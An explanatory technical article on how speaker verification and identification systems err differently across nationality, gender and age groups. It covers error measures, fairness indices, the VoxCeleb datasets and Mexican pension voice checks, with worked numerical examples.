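# Demographic performance differences in speaker verification and speaker identification systems

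## What do speaker verification and identification systems do, and what goes wrong when they err?

Speaker recognition is the use of software to work out who is speaking from the sound of their voice. Banks use it to check callers, smart speakers use it to tell household members apart, and investigators use it to compare recordings. All such systems make mistakes, and researchers have found that error rates differ between groups, for instance by nationality, accent, gender or age. They disagree about which groups fare worse and why. Much of that disagreement comes from differences in what counts as an error, which depends on the task.

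Speaker verification decides whether two recordings, or a recording and a stored voice profile, come from the same person. When a caller gives her name as Mrs García, the system compares her voice only with Mrs García's profile. Speaker identification picks the speaker out of a set of enrolled speakers, whose voice profiles the system already holds. In closed-set identification, the speaker is certain to be enrolled, so the system returns the best match and can err only by naming the wrong person. In open-set identification, the speaker may be a stranger. A smart speaker in a living room has to work this way because a guest may talk to it. It can confuse two members of the family, fail to recognise one of them, or mistake the guest for someone who lives there. Lepage and Dehak (2026) limit *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition*, a review of training methods, to verification because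 it matches the main real-world uses. Most audits of group differences also cover only verification.

Speech recognition works on the same recordings as speaker recognition, but it turns speech into text, and ideally its output would not depend on who is talking. A speaker recognition system should distinguish people regardless of the words they say. Toussaint Hutiri and Ding (2022), in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*, cited well-documented racial gaps in commercial speech-to-text systems and expected to find similar harms in speaker recognition. That was reasonable, but an accent can affect the two technologies differently. An unfamiliar accent makes words harder to transcribe, which disadvantages the person who has it. In speaker verification, an accent might make its speakers hard to tell from one another, or it might set one speaker apart from everyone else in the test.

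### From a voice to a decision

The process starts with enrolment, when the customer speaks and the system stores a profile. Some systems are text-dependent, meaning the customer says the same phrase every time. Santander's bank in Mexico had one in 2014. According to Biometric Update's *Nuance deploys voice biometrics for customer authentication at Banco Santander Mexico*, 1.7 million customers had enrolled in a telephone service in which they said "At Banco Santander my voice is my password". Text-independent systems work on any speech. This is the more general problem, because the software has to distinguish differences between people from differences between the words spoken at enrolment and in the later call.

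Next the software turns the sound into acoustic features. It cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and measures each frame's energy in a set of frequency bands. In *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning*, Li, Cheng and Li (2025) used 25-millisecond frames, started a new one every 10 milliseconds, and computed 80 values for each. At those settings, three seconds of speech become about 300 frames and 24,000 values.

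A neural network reduces these to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers whose length does not depend on how long the person talked. In the system of Li and colleagues, the list has 256 numbers. The network pools many frames into one list, in simple designs by taking the mean and standard deviation of each value over time. Engineers train the network on labelled recordings of thousands of people so that embeddings of the same person's recordings are close together and embeddings of different people's recordings are far apart. In *Overview of Speaker Modeling and Its Applications*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) define the goal as making any two recordings of one speaker more similar to each other than any recording of that speaker is to any recording of someone else. Real systems do not fully achieve this. The network also learns only the differences that separate the people in its training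 data, and these may be less useful for telling other people apart.

To compare two embeddings **a** and **b**, most current systems compute their cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The cosine similarity between two embeddings lies between −1 and 1. With embeddings of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. The system compares this score with a threshold, accepting the speaker if the score is above it and rejecting the speaker if the score is below it. For closed-set identification, the system computes a score for every enrolled profile and chooses the profile with the highest score. For open-set identification, it also checks whether that highest score is above a threshold.

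Most systems apply a shared threshold to all users, whatever their group. But a raw cosine score of 0.5, for example, can be stronger evidence for one speaker or telephone line than for another. Engineers therefore often add a calibration step, which adjusts the scores so that, as far as their data allow, a given score represents the same strength of evidence for every speaker and condition.

### Counting the errors

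A trial is a comparison of two recordings. It is a genuine trial if both come from the same speaker and an impostor trial if they do not. The false accept rate is the share of impostor trials that the system accepts, and the false reject rate is the share of genuine trials that it rejects. In the standard tests, the impostors are other people talking in their own voices. The use of played-back recordings or cloned voices is known as spoofing and has its own tests.

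Suppose a bank tries out a system on 1,000 genuine calls and 1,000 impostor calls, at two thresholds (the figures are invented):

| Threshold | Genuine calls refused | Impostor calls accepted | False reject rate | False accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20 | 50 | 2% | 5% |
| 0.55 | 60 | 5 | 6% | 0.5% |

Raising the threshold keeps out 45 more impostors but also turns away 40 more customers. The model and the callers are the same in both rows. A detection error trade-off curve plots the two error rates against each other over all possible thresholds, and whoever runs the system has to choose a point on it.

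Researchers like to summarise both kinds of error in a single number, such as the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the false accept and false reject rates are equal. In the example it must lie between 2% and 5%. The EER is easy to compare across papers, but it treats the two errors as equally important, and Toussaint Hutiri and Ding note that in most applications, keeping one of them low is much more important. For that reason the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has run speaker recognition evaluations since 1996, does not promote it.

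NIST's evaluations use a detection cost instead. At a threshold θ it is

cost(θ) = Cᵣ · p · FRR(θ) + Cₐ · (1 − p) · FAR(θ)

where FRR and FAR are the false reject and false accept rates, Cᵣ and Cₐ are the costs of one false reject and one false accept, and p is the assumed share of genuine trials. The minimum over all thresholds is the minDCF. Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026), in *OpenSVBench*, set both costs to 1 and p to 0.05, as NIST did in 2019, and then divide by the smaller of Cᵣ · p and Cₐ · (1 − p), here 0.05. On this scale a system that simply refuses everybody scores 1. The bank's lower threshold costs 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0485, or 0.97 after the division, which is hardly better than refusing everybody. The higher threshold costs 0.00775, or 0.155.

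These weights assume that 95% of trials are impostor attempts. If 99% of the bank's callers are who they say they are, and the two kinds of error still count equally, the lower threshold does better, at about 0.020 (before any division) against 0.059 for the higher one. If the bank also treats one successful fraud as being as bad as 100 refused customers, the higher threshold is slightly better again, at 0.064 against 0.070. Benchmarks usually reuse existing weights. Toussaint Hutiri and Ding call the choice of weights a normative decision and say that researchers have given it very little attention.

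EER and minDCF also make a system look slightly better than it would in use, because the tester sets the threshold after the test, using the correct answers. A bank has to set its threshold before any calls come in.

Identification compares a voice with many profiles, and each comparison is another chance for a false accept, so a threshold that suits verification can be useless for searching a large collection. At the higher threshold above, an outsider has a 0.5% chance of matching any one profile. The chance of at least one match is about 2% against a household of four and over 99% against a list of 1,000 people, if the comparisons are independent. They are not quite independent, since some voices resemble many others.

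### Falling error rates

The first automatic systems, in the 1960s, matched spectrograms, which are pictures of the energy in a voice over time. By the turn of the century, the leading approach was to describe the range of sounds in many people's speech with a statistical model called a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of bell curves, and then shift that general model towards each enrolled speaker. The i-vector compressed the result into one short list of numbers. According to Wang and colleagues, i-vectors outperformed early neural networks until the x-vector, an embedding from a network trained to identify the speaker of a whole stretch of speech. The latest systems start from a large speech model pretrained on unlabelled audio, for instance by predicting masked pieces of it, which engineers then fine-tune with speaker labels. Li and colleagues built on w2v-BERT 2.0, which has roughly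 600 million parameters and was trained on 4.5 million hours of speech in 143 languages.

Li and colleagues' system reached an EER of 0.14% on VoxCeleb1-O, the most familiar test in the field, and 0.12% after score calibration. In the same comparison, ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used neural network without pretraining, had an EER of 0.87%. Pretraining does not account for the whole gain, since a large network without it reached 0.17% when trained, like Li and colleagues' system, on a second large collection of labelled speech as well as the usual data. The low error rate on VoxCeleb1-O also does not carry over to other recording conditions. Shangguan and colleagues tested a public model built on w2v-BERT 2.0 under eleven kinds of recording condition, and its EER averaged 9.96%.

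VoxCeleb1-O is also small. It has 37,720 trials, half of them genuine, so an EER of 0.14% comes to about 26 false acceptances and 26 false rejections. The trials come from 40 people, chosen because their names begin with E. About 15 are women, 25 are from the United States and three are Irish, so the test can't support reliable conclusions about demographic groups.

### VoxCeleb and Common Voice

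VoxCeleb1, which researchers at Oxford released in 2017, holds 153,516 clips of 1,251 celebrities, taken from YouTube videos that include chatter, laughter and recordings from poor microphones. VoxCeleb2, the usual training set, has close to a million clips of 5,994 other people. The names in VoxCeleb1 came from a face recognition dataset, which was built from frequently searched names that also appear in the Internet Movie Database. Software then tracked the faces in each video, worked out whose lips matched the sound, and kept the clip only if a face recognition model confirmed the celebrity's identity. Toussaint Hutiri and Ding point out that people whom the face model fails to recognise are therefore left out of the voice data.

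In VoxCeleb1, a reported 55% of speakers are men and 64% are US nationals, with another 17% from the United Kingdom and 4% from Canada. In VoxCeleb2, 61% are men and 29% are from the United States, still the largest nationality. Most speakers are between 20 and 50. The datasets' creators took each celebrity's citizenship from Wikipedia and used it as a sign of accent. Citizenship is a rough guide at best, because citizens of one country can have many different accents and, in a country like India, many different first languages. Gender has two values, and the dataset's description does not explain how they were assigned.

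Two longer trial lists draw on all or nearly all of VoxCeleb1. VoxCeleb1-E pairs speakers at random, while VoxCeleb1-H pairs only people of the same gender and nationality, which removes the easy impostor trials that compare a man's voice with a woman's. Li and colleagues' system, which scored 0.14% on the small list, scored 0.31% on VoxCeleb1-E and 0.73% on VoxCeleb1-H before calibration. So the choice of impostors can change the same model's error rate by a factor of two or more.

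Mozilla's Common Voice is a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud into their own computers and phones, in many languages. Other volunteers check the recordings. Contributors can state their age band, gender and accent. These self-reported labels are an advantage over looking speakers up on Wikipedia, but many people leave them blank, and an audit by group has to exclude those people. Because the speech is read and one person's clips often come from one microphone in one room, genuine trials are probably easier than they would be between two telephone calls made months apart. Like celebrities, the volunteers are not a random sample of a country's population.

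### Who bears the cost of each error

In telephone banking, a false accept lets a stranger into an account, and a false reject makes a customer answer security questions or wait for an agent. The bank can lose money from a false accept, while the customer mostly loses time from a false reject, so the bank has reason to set a strict threshold. But that burdens customers whose voices are repeatedly rejected. A threshold that is strict for the average customer may also still be lax for a group whose voices score unusually high against one another.

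A false accept by a voice assistant is partly a privacy problem, because a device that mistakes a visitor or a voice on the television for its owner may send the audio to the company's servers. After a false reject, the device does not respond to its owner. The likely impostors are relatives, who often share an accent and sometimes sound alike. Toussaint Hutiri and Ding argue that even VoxCeleb1-H is a poor test of whether a system can tell family members apart.

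Being accepted by the system is convenient for a bank customer, but in a forensic investigation it can make an innocent person a suspect. A false reject may remove the real speaker from the inquiry. Investigators may also search a collection of voices for a shortlist before they compare anyone closely, in which case the calculation for the 1,000-person list applies. Toussaint Hutiri and Ding warn that false accepts can amplify existing bias in criminal justice. This could happen even if the model has no fault. For example, if the police hold more recordings of one group, its members face more comparisons and so more chances of a false match.

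A pension check in Mexico shows how serious a false reject can be. Pensioners there must periodically prove that they are still alive, or their payments stop. In *Pensiones BBVA Bancomer implementa biometría de voz*, a 2017 case study by the software company Nuance, a manager at the BBVA group's pension insurer says customers had to visit one of its 61 branches at least twice a year, and that the round trip took some of them up to eight hours. From September 2016 they could telephone instead. They enrolled by repeating a phrase three times, and within a year 40,000 of them had passed the check by voice.

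BBVA moved to a new supplier, Veridas, in June 2021. According to Veridas (2025), a pensioner enrols once at a branch with five seconds of speech, then gets a call every six months and talks for three seconds. The pensioner can talk about anything, in any language or dialect, and can use a landline. More than 147,000 people had enrolled, and the system had made 359,000 checks. When it works, this is a real improvement for someone who is frail and lives far from a branch. A false accept would mean that the insurer keeps paying a pension after the pensioner has died. A false reject means that a living pensioner has to travel to the branch. As Toussaint Hutiri and Ding observe, a group with a higher false reject rate would have to make more of these trips.

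The published figures don't show clearly how often this happens. Biometric Update's *Veridas face biometrics upgraded, voice biometrics deployed for pensioner verification* repeated the supplier's claim of 99.9% accuracy, which combines the two types of error. BBVA Pensiones México's *Reporte sobre la Solvencia y Condición Financiera 2025* (2026) confirms that the service was still running at the end of 2025 and puts its "aceptación" at more than 96% of pensioners, but this may well mean that they were willing to use the service, not that it recognised them. For a similar service at Pensiones Banorte, another Mexican pension insurer, Nuance gives an authentication success rate of 98%. If the other 2% were living pensioners whom the system failed to recognise, the same rate over BBVA's 359,000 checks would mean about 7,000 failed calls. None of these figures separates older pensioners from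 younger ones, women from men, or speakers of Spanish from speakers of indigenous languages.

Small differences in refusal rates add up when a pensioner is checked twice a year. Over ten years, a 1% chance of refusal at each call becomes an 18% chance of at least one refusal, and a 3% chance becomes 46%. These figures assume that calls are independent, which makes the system look better than it is, because a voice that has aged or weakened since enrolment is likely to fail the next time as well.

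Something similar has happened with faces. Notife's *Indignación* (2025) reports that the family of 96-year-old Fidelia Vásquez Nuño took her by ambulance and on a stretcher into a BBVA branch in Oaxaca. Her pension had stopped six months earlier because of a fault in her biometric record. According to her daughter, the bank said that her features no longer matched those on file.

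## How is a difference between groups measured, and why do studies of the same data disagree?

In 2022, two research teams tested speaker verification models trained on VoxCeleb2, both using VoxCeleb1 as the test set, and reached opposite conclusions. Toussaint Hutiri and Ding's audit found worse performance for women and for people from outside the United States. In *Adversarial Reweighting for Speaker Verification Fairness*, Jin, Ju and colleagues at Amazon tested a training method that gives extra weight to examples a model handles badly. Before they applied it, their model had an EER of 0.69% for women and 1.39% for men, and it did better on UK speakers (0.72%) than on US speakers (1.09%).

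*As Biased as You Measure* (Hutiri, Patel and colleagues, 2024) points out the contradiction and attributes it partly to measurement. To compare groups, researchers have to choose an error measure, decide whether to use a difference or a ratio, and often combine many comparisons into one number. Each choice can change which group appears worse off. The two teams also do not seem to have compared the same pairs of recordings, so measurement is probably only part of the explanation.

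### Separate thresholds and a shared threshold

Jin and colleagues reported only equal error rates (EERs). Each group's EER is calculated from its own trials, so the EERs for women and men usually correspond to different thresholds, whereas a deployed system normally uses one threshold for everyone. Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026) therefore do not treat gaps between group EERs as a test of fairness in deployed systems. In *InterBias-SV*, a benchmark that combines noise, phone codecs and changes in speaking style, they call for measuring error rates at a common threshold chosen on separate data.

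An invented example shows what separate EERs can hide. In group A, genuine trials score 0.70 on average and impostor trials 0.20. In group C the averages are 0.80 and 0.30. All the scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.10. Taken alone, the groups are equally easy to verify. The best threshold is 0.45 for A and 0.55 for C, in each case 2.5 standard deviations from both averages, and so both groups have an EER of 0.62%. With a shared threshold the picture changes:

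| Shared threshold | False accept rate, A | False accept rate, C | False reject rate, A | False reject rate, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.62% | 6.7% | 0.62% | 0.02% |
| 0.50 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 0.55 | 0.02% | 0.62% | 6.7% | 0.62% |

At a threshold of 0.45, the system accepts impostors in group C who score at least 1.5 standard deviations above the impostor average, and 6.7% of them do. That is eleven times the rate in group A, although the system almost never refuses a genuine member of C. At 0.55, group A is at a disadvantage instead, because the system refuses its members in 6.7% of genuine trials. If the groups are equally large, pooling them gives an EER of about 1.2%, twice the figure for either group.

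Real scores can behave in the same way. In *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024), Chouchane, Busch and colleagues tested five models on speakers of nine nationalities, setting each model to the threshold that gave its overall EER. One public model, ResNetSE34V2, accepted 6.11% of impostors in the Indian group and rejected no genuine speakers. In the German group, it accepted 2.31% of impostors and rejected 6.34% of genuine speakers. Each nationality had only eight speakers, so the results are weak evidence about Indian or German voices in general.

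In *SVEva Fair*, a forerunner of their 2022 audit, Toussaint and Ding (2021) calculated each group's detection cost at the threshold that was best for the whole of VoxCeleb1-H and at the threshold that was best for that group. For UK women, the cost was 0.0113 at the shared threshold and 0.0086 at their own. For US women, it was 0.0071 and 0.0070. UK women's cost was therefore 59% higher than US women's at the shared threshold, but only 23% higher when each group had its own. A study that reports only a separate EER for each group can miss much of a gap like this, which may be one reason why UK speakers look so well served in Jin and colleagues' results.

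### Subtracting or dividing

Hutiri, Patel and colleagues ran their own test with ResNet-34, a public 34-layer neural network trained on VoxCeleb2. Their main trial list was VoxCeleb1-I, which is harder than VoxCeleb1-H and treats speakers more evenly. The overall EER was 3.66%, against 2.40% on VoxCeleb1-H. They tested eight nationalities and published EERs for the best and worst served:

| Speakers | Men | Women |
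|---|---|---|
| All eight nationalities | 3.58% | 3.76% |
| Australia | 4.36% | 2.79% |
| Germany | 3.01% | 10.64% |
| India | 3.22% | 7.03% |
| Norway | 8.21% | 4.59% |
| United States | 3.00% | 3.25% |

Women have a slightly higher EER than men here, but in Jin and colleagues' test, women's EER was half of men's. Both teams used the EER, so the choice of error measure can't explain the contradiction. Both models were also trained on VoxCeleb2 and use the same network design from the same public toolkit.

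The choice of measure matters for other groups. Australian women have the lowest EER, but German men have the lowest detection cost. Indian men have an EER 12% below the average but a detection cost 57% above it, so the same people on the same trials look favoured by EER and disadvantaged by detection cost. German women's EER is 3.8 times that of Australian women, while their detection cost is 1.7 times as high.

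Once the error measure *b* is settled, the simplest comparisons for a group *g* are

difference = b(g) − b(best group)

ratio = b(g) / b(average)

Hutiri, Patel and colleagues also used the negative natural logarithm of the ratio. A group with the average error rate scores zero, a group with a lower error rate scores above zero, and groups with half and double the average rate are equally far from zero.

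They recommend ratios, mainly because differences depend on the size of the numbers being compared. In their test, the gap between men and women is 0.18 percentage points in EER and about 0.001 in detection cost, and these two gaps can't be compared directly. As ratios, women's EER is 5% higher than men's, and their detection cost is 11% higher.

One problem with ratios is that they depend on which outcome the tester counts. False reject rates of 10% and 20% differ by a factor of two, but the corresponding success rates, 90% and 80%, differ by a factor of only 1.125. Another problem is that ratios don't show how many people an error affects. For every 100,000 impostor calls, false accept rates of 1% and 3% result in 1,000 and 3,000 accepted calls, while rates of 0.001% and 0.003% result in one and three, but the ratio is the same in both cases.

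A ratio also depends on the rate used as its denominator. Toussaint and Ding reported that Indian women's false accept rate at the shared threshold was 13 times the average, but the figures in their table fit a comparison with US men. US men have a ratio of exactly 1 for both kinds of error, and nearly all the other large groups have a false accept ratio well above 1, which is impossible if 1 is the average. Weighted by the number of speakers, the average of the published ratios is about 2.5, which would put Indian women at roughly five times the average.

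Kamel and colleagues' argument for absolute gaps is compatible with the 2024 advice from Hutiri, Patel and colleagues to divide one error rate by another, although the two seem to conflict. Kamel and colleagues were rejecting a different ratio. They measured the gap between men's and women's equal error rates (EERs) in clean speech and in noise for 12 models, then divided the noisy gap by the clean one. Some models had almost no gap in clean speech, so the results ranged from −157.6 to +193.7, which is useless. A gap near zero is a normal, even desirable, result, whereas dividing one error rate by another goes wrong only when errors are very rare.

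The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), accepts both the difference and the ratio between groups' error rates. In its example, false accept rates of 1% and 3% differ by two percentage points or by a factor of three. Reporting the rates themselves is safest, because readers can then calculate either measure.

### Putting many groups into one number

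With eight nationalities and two genders there are 16 groups and 120 possible pairs, so researchers often look for a single index. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR), which came from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, uses the largest gap between any two groups. At a threshold θ it is

FDR(θ) = 1 − [α · (largest gap in FAR) + (1 − α) · (largest gap in FRR)]

where FAR and FRR are the false accept and false reject rates and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on false accepts. An FDR of 1 means no difference between groups.

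Normalised Reliability Bias (NRB) started as a measure for devices that listen for a wake word. It averages the groups' distances from the overall rate on a logarithmic scale:

NRB = (1/G) · Σ |ln(b(g) / b(average))|

where G is the number of groups. Here 0 means no difference and there is no upper limit. If every group's error rate were either double or half the average, the NRB would be 0.69.

Hutiri, Patel and colleagues applied both measures to a high-security system, where only false accepts matter (α = 1) and the threshold gives an overall false accept rate of 0.1%. The FDR was about 0.99, which indicates almost no bias. The NRB was about 0.65, which means that a typical group's rate was either nearly double the average or little more than half of it. Indian men had the highest false accept rate, about 0.5%, and US men had one of the lowest, about 0.04%. The FDR here is 1 minus the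 difference between the highest and lowest rates, so it is always close to 1 when the rates are this small. Even if impostors had been accepted as Indian men 5% of the time, 50 times the overall rate, the FDR would still have been about 0.95. The NRB is based on ratios between rates, so it doesn't depend on how small the rates are.

The team concludes that NRB is right and FDR misleading. They imagine a thief who tries to unlock a stolen device once a minute. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, the thief needs about 17 hours to have a good chance of getting in, but at 0.5% only three and a half. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but one person's voice would score much the same each time. More realistically, five times as many thieves would get in at 0.5% as at 0.1%. Either way, the difference is worth knowing about, and an FDR of 0.99 conceals it.

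Other indices try to avoid both the FDR's insensitivity and the lack of a ceiling. The Inequity Rate, from scientists at NIST, multiplies the ratio of the highest to the lowest false accept rate by the same ratio for false rejects, after raising them to the powers α and 1 − α. The Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE) borrows the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. For error rates x₁ to xₙ in n groups, with mean x̄, it is

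G = n/(n − 1) · ΣᵢΣⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² x̄)

GARBE is then α · G(FAR) + (1 − α) · G(FRR), with 0 for equal treatment and 1 for the greatest inequality.

The false accept rates of groups A and C at the threshold of 0.45 show how the measures behave. The right-hand column makes both rates ten times smaller:

| Measure, false accepts only | Rates of 0.62% and 6.7% | Rates of 0.062% and 0.67% |
|---|---|---|
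| Difference | 6.1 points | 0.6 points |
| Highest divided by lowest | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Fairness Discrepancy Rate | 0.94 | 0.994 |
| Normalised Reliability Bias | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.83 | 0.83 |

In *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) tested the FDR and the Inequity Rate on face recognition error rates. Their criteria were that both kinds of error contribute on a sensible scale, that the index have a minimum and a maximum, and that it be computable when some group has no errors. The FDR fails the first criterion. The Inequity Rate has no maximum and cannot be computed when the lowest error rate is zero. GARBE meets all three criteria, but this is weaker evidence in its favor than it may seem, because Howard and colleagues proposed both GARBE and the criteria.

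Chouchane and colleagues repeated the analysis with voices and reached the same conclusion. At an overall false accept rate of 0.1%, they could compute the Inequity Rate for only one of their five models, because in the other four at least one nationality had no false accepts. The Inequity Rate for that one model was 13.35. Across thresholds giving false accept rates from 0.1% to 10%, they could compute it in only 8.6% of cases, and some values reached 200.

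But GARBE can be high by chance when there are few errors, a weakness that none of the criteria covers. The test had 2,208 impostor trials per nationality, so a false accept rate of 0.1% means about 20 false accepts across the nine nationalities. If all nine had the same true rate and the trials were independent, at least one nationality would still have no false accepts about 64% of the time, and the Gini coefficient for false accepts would average about 0.37. Chouchane and colleagues report a median of 0.55. Some of that inequality is probably real, but much of it would appear even if the true rates were equal.

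The same problem affects their finding that the fairest model, ResNetSE34L, was also the least accurate, with an EER of 3.01%. A model that makes more errors gives a steadier estimate for each group and so, other things being equal, a lower Gini coefficient. More fundamentally, a fairness index is not enough on its own because a system that accepts everybody treats all groups equally, as Vemury and Howard (2022) note in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*.

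Toussaint and Ding's Fairness Index has a different flaw: a higher cost for one group can be offset by a lower cost for another. The index takes the groups whose detection cost is above the overall cost and adds up the amounts by which their cost ratios exceed 1. The published values for two models, 16.06 and 16.14, were calculated without subtracting 1 from each ratio; by the formula they should be 6.06 and 6.14. With either pair of values, the models look equally fair. Yet Indian women's cost was 2.6 times the overall cost in one model and 3.3 times in the other, while Norwegian men's fell from 2.6 to 2.1 times.

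To compare two groups, the ISO/IEC standard uses the difference or the ratio. For more than two, it uses the Gini coefficient or the highest error rate divided by the geometric mean, which for groups A and C is 3.3. Indices that merge several such measures appear only in a non-binding annex. The standard leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a difference is acceptable. It also says that testers should not guess a person's group from the biometric sample, and that where they report results by sex, they must determine sex from self-report or DNA. VoxCeleb's labels would probably not meet that requirement. The standard was published in October 2024, and ISO/IEC already lists it as due for revision.

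NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, an ongoing test of face recognition, reports several measures for every algorithm: the best and worst false accept rates, their ratio, the Gini coefficient and a measure closely related to NRB. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports that the company Fime and academic partners also found no single measure reliable for faces. The voice results don't suggest that speaker verification is different.

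### Which recordings to compare

If one group had easier trials than another, no formula can make the comparison fair. *Design Guidelines for Inclusive Speaker Verification Evaluation Datasets* (Hutiri, Gorce and Ding, 2022) grades trials by difficulty. An impostor trial is trivial if the speakers differ in both gender and nationality, easy if only gender differs, medium if only nationality differs, and hard if the speakers share both. Hard trials are closer to real use, where a likely impostor is a relative or a colleague. In its face recognition tests, NIST similarly compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

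A genuine trial is trivial if both clips come from the same recording, because then the microphone and background match as well as the voice. VoxCeleb1-H contains only hard impostor trials, but about 12% of its genuine trials are trivial, ranging from 8.5% for Irish speakers to 17% for Germans and Italians. If a model rejected 10% of genuine trials from separate recordings and none from the same recording for every group, its false reject rate would be 9.2% for Irish speakers and 8.3% for Germans, solely because the Germans have more trivial trials.

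Hutiri, Gorce and Ding built VoxCeleb1-I to remove this problem. The list has no same-recording pairs, and every speaker gets 520 genuine trials and 520 impostor trials against people of the same gender and nationality. With the threshold set for a false accept rate of 1%, the false reject rate was 15%, compared with 5% on VoxCeleb1-H. The harder genuine trials can't be the main cause of the increase, although the researchers attribute it to them. If 12% of trials produce no errors, dropping them raises a 5% rate only to about 5.7%. Most of the increase must come from the other changes. The new list counts every speaker equally, and its new impostor pairs may have raised the threshold.

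This helps explain the contradiction between the 2022 studies. Jin and colleagues do not name their trial list, saying only that they followed the protocol of the VoxCeleb2 paper, which introduced VoxCeleb1-E and VoxCeleb1-H. Their overall EER was 1.17%, about half of what a model of the same design scored on VoxCeleb1-H, so they probably used either the random pairs of VoxCeleb1-E or the small list of 40 speakers. With random pairs, a US speaker's impostor is another American in about 64% of trials, while a UK speaker's impostor is British in only about 17%. Impostors are therefore easier to reject for UK speakers, whose EER would be lower than that of US speakers even if the model handled both accents equally well.

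Random pairing explains the result for women much less well. The impostor would be a man in about 55% of women's trials and a woman in about 45% of men's trials. This would make women's trials slightly easier, but hardly enough to halve their EER.

Even when the rules for building a trial list stay the same, the results depend on which recordings are paired. Hutiri, Gorce and Ding made five versions of a list for 54 Canadian speakers, with 50 same-speaker and 50 impostor trials per speaker, and changed only the pairings. The detection cost was 30% higher in the worst version than in the best. The variation was smallest for the 215 UK speakers and largest for the 26 Indian speakers. It shrank with more trials per speaker, and they recommend at least 500 impostor trials for each.

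### Why the number of people matters most

More trials with the same people make the estimate steadier for those people, but they do not show how it would change with others from the same group. Some people have voices that a model often refuses, and all their trials tend to fail together. If each of n people makes m attempts, and the correlation between one person's attempts is ρ, the test carries about as much information as

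n · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent trials. With 400 people, ten attempts each and a correlation of 0.2, the 4,000 trials are worth about 1,430. Doubling the attempts raises that only to about 1,670, and no number of attempts can take it past 2,000. Doubling the people raises it to about 2,860.

*Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates* (Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether groups' error rates differ by more than chance. The test resamples people, keeping each person's attempts together, and records the largest deviation that chance produces in any group. In the paper's simulations, everybody had the same underlying false reject rate of 2.5% and ten attempts, with a correlation of 0.2. With 400 people split into six groups, the 95th percentile of that deviation was 3.0 percentage points, more than the error rate itself. With 1,200 people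 it was 1.6 points. Ratios were far less stable. Their 95th percentile was 2.5 with 1,200 people but 290 with 400, because some groups had almost no errors to divide by.

The striking figures for VoxCeleb1-I therefore look less reliable. VoxCeleb1-H contains five German women. If the same five are in VoxCeleb1-I, and trials from the same speaker have a correlation of 0.2, their 2,600 genuine trials give only about as much information as 25 independent ones. An error rate of 10.6% would then have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, compared with about 0.7 points for the 431 US men. The correlation of 0.2 comes from the simulations, not from measurements of voices, so it is only a guide. The German men, who had the lowest detection cost, can number at most four, because VoxCeleb1-H includes every combination of gender and nationality with at least five people and has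 no German men.

False accept rates are even less reliable, because each impostor trial involves two people. Five women form only ten pairs, so each pair appears about 260 times, and two women who sound alike could determine the group's false accept rate. The 15 Indian men in VoxCeleb1-H form only 105 pairs. If VoxCeleb1-I has the same men, their false accept rate of 0.5% comes to about 39 accepted trials out of 7,800, and a few men with similar voices could account for all of them.

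Comparisons of men with women include more people, at least on the longer lists. If Jin and colleagues used VoxCeleb1-E, which has about 560 women and 690 men, the 0.70-point gap between the EERs for men and women is nearly three times its standard error at the same assumed correlation, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If they used the list of 40 speakers, the standard error is about 1.4 points, twice the gap.

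## Do the systems make more errors for some nationalities, accents and languages?

The best-known evidence on nationality is a 2022 audit by Toussaint Hutiri and Ding, which found that two public models performed worse for women and for people from outside the United States. The organisers of the VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge had released the models as baselines. Later studies grouped speakers by accent or language instead of citizenship. The accent studies suggest that the systems can often tell speakers apart but use the wrong score threshold for a match.

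### The audit of the VoxCeleb challenge

Both models are 34-layer neural networks that learned from VoxCeleb2. ResNetSE34V2, built for accuracy, has 8 million parameters. ResNetSE34L, built to run quickly on phones and smart speakers, has 1.4 million. The researchers ran the models on the three VoxCeleb1 trial lists and set the threshold where the detection cost for the whole list was lowest. They then sorted the trials by the gender and nationality of the enrolled speaker. This gave 18 groups from 11 countries, and for each group they calculated

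bias = group's detection cost / overall detection cost

with both costs at the shared threshold. A ratio above 1 means that the group fares worse than the list as a whole.

The two error rates were published only as ratios to a baseline, which is described as the average but appears to be the rate for US men. If so, Indian women had 13 times the false accept rate of US men and about 1.3 times their false reject rate.

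Because the detection cost is a fixed sum of the two error rates, it is possible to work back to the rates themselves. On the scale of the published costs, a group's cost is its false reject rate plus 19 times its false accept rate (0.95 divided by 0.05 is 19). The costs and ratios for US men and Indian women then give two equations with two unknowns. The solution is a false accept rate of 0.11% and a false reject rate of 11% for US men, and it reproduces the published costs of the other 16 groups to within about 1%. These are the results for some of the groups on VoxCeleb1-H, with the error rates worked out in this way:

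| Group | Speakers | Cost relative to overall | False accept rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US men | 431 | 0.84 | 0.11% | 11% |
| US women | 368 | 0.92 | 0.22% | 10% |
| UK men | 127 | 0.95 | 0.37% | 7.7% |
| UK women | 88 | 1.46 | 0.83% | 6.8% |
| Canadian men | 29 | 0.73 | 0.05% | 10% |
| Canadian women | 25 | 1.45 | 0.33% | 16% |
| Indian men | 15 | 1.22 | 0.71% | 5.5% |
| Norwegian men | 13 | 2.57 | 0.65% | 28% |
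| Indian women | 11 | 2.58 | 1.4% | 14% |
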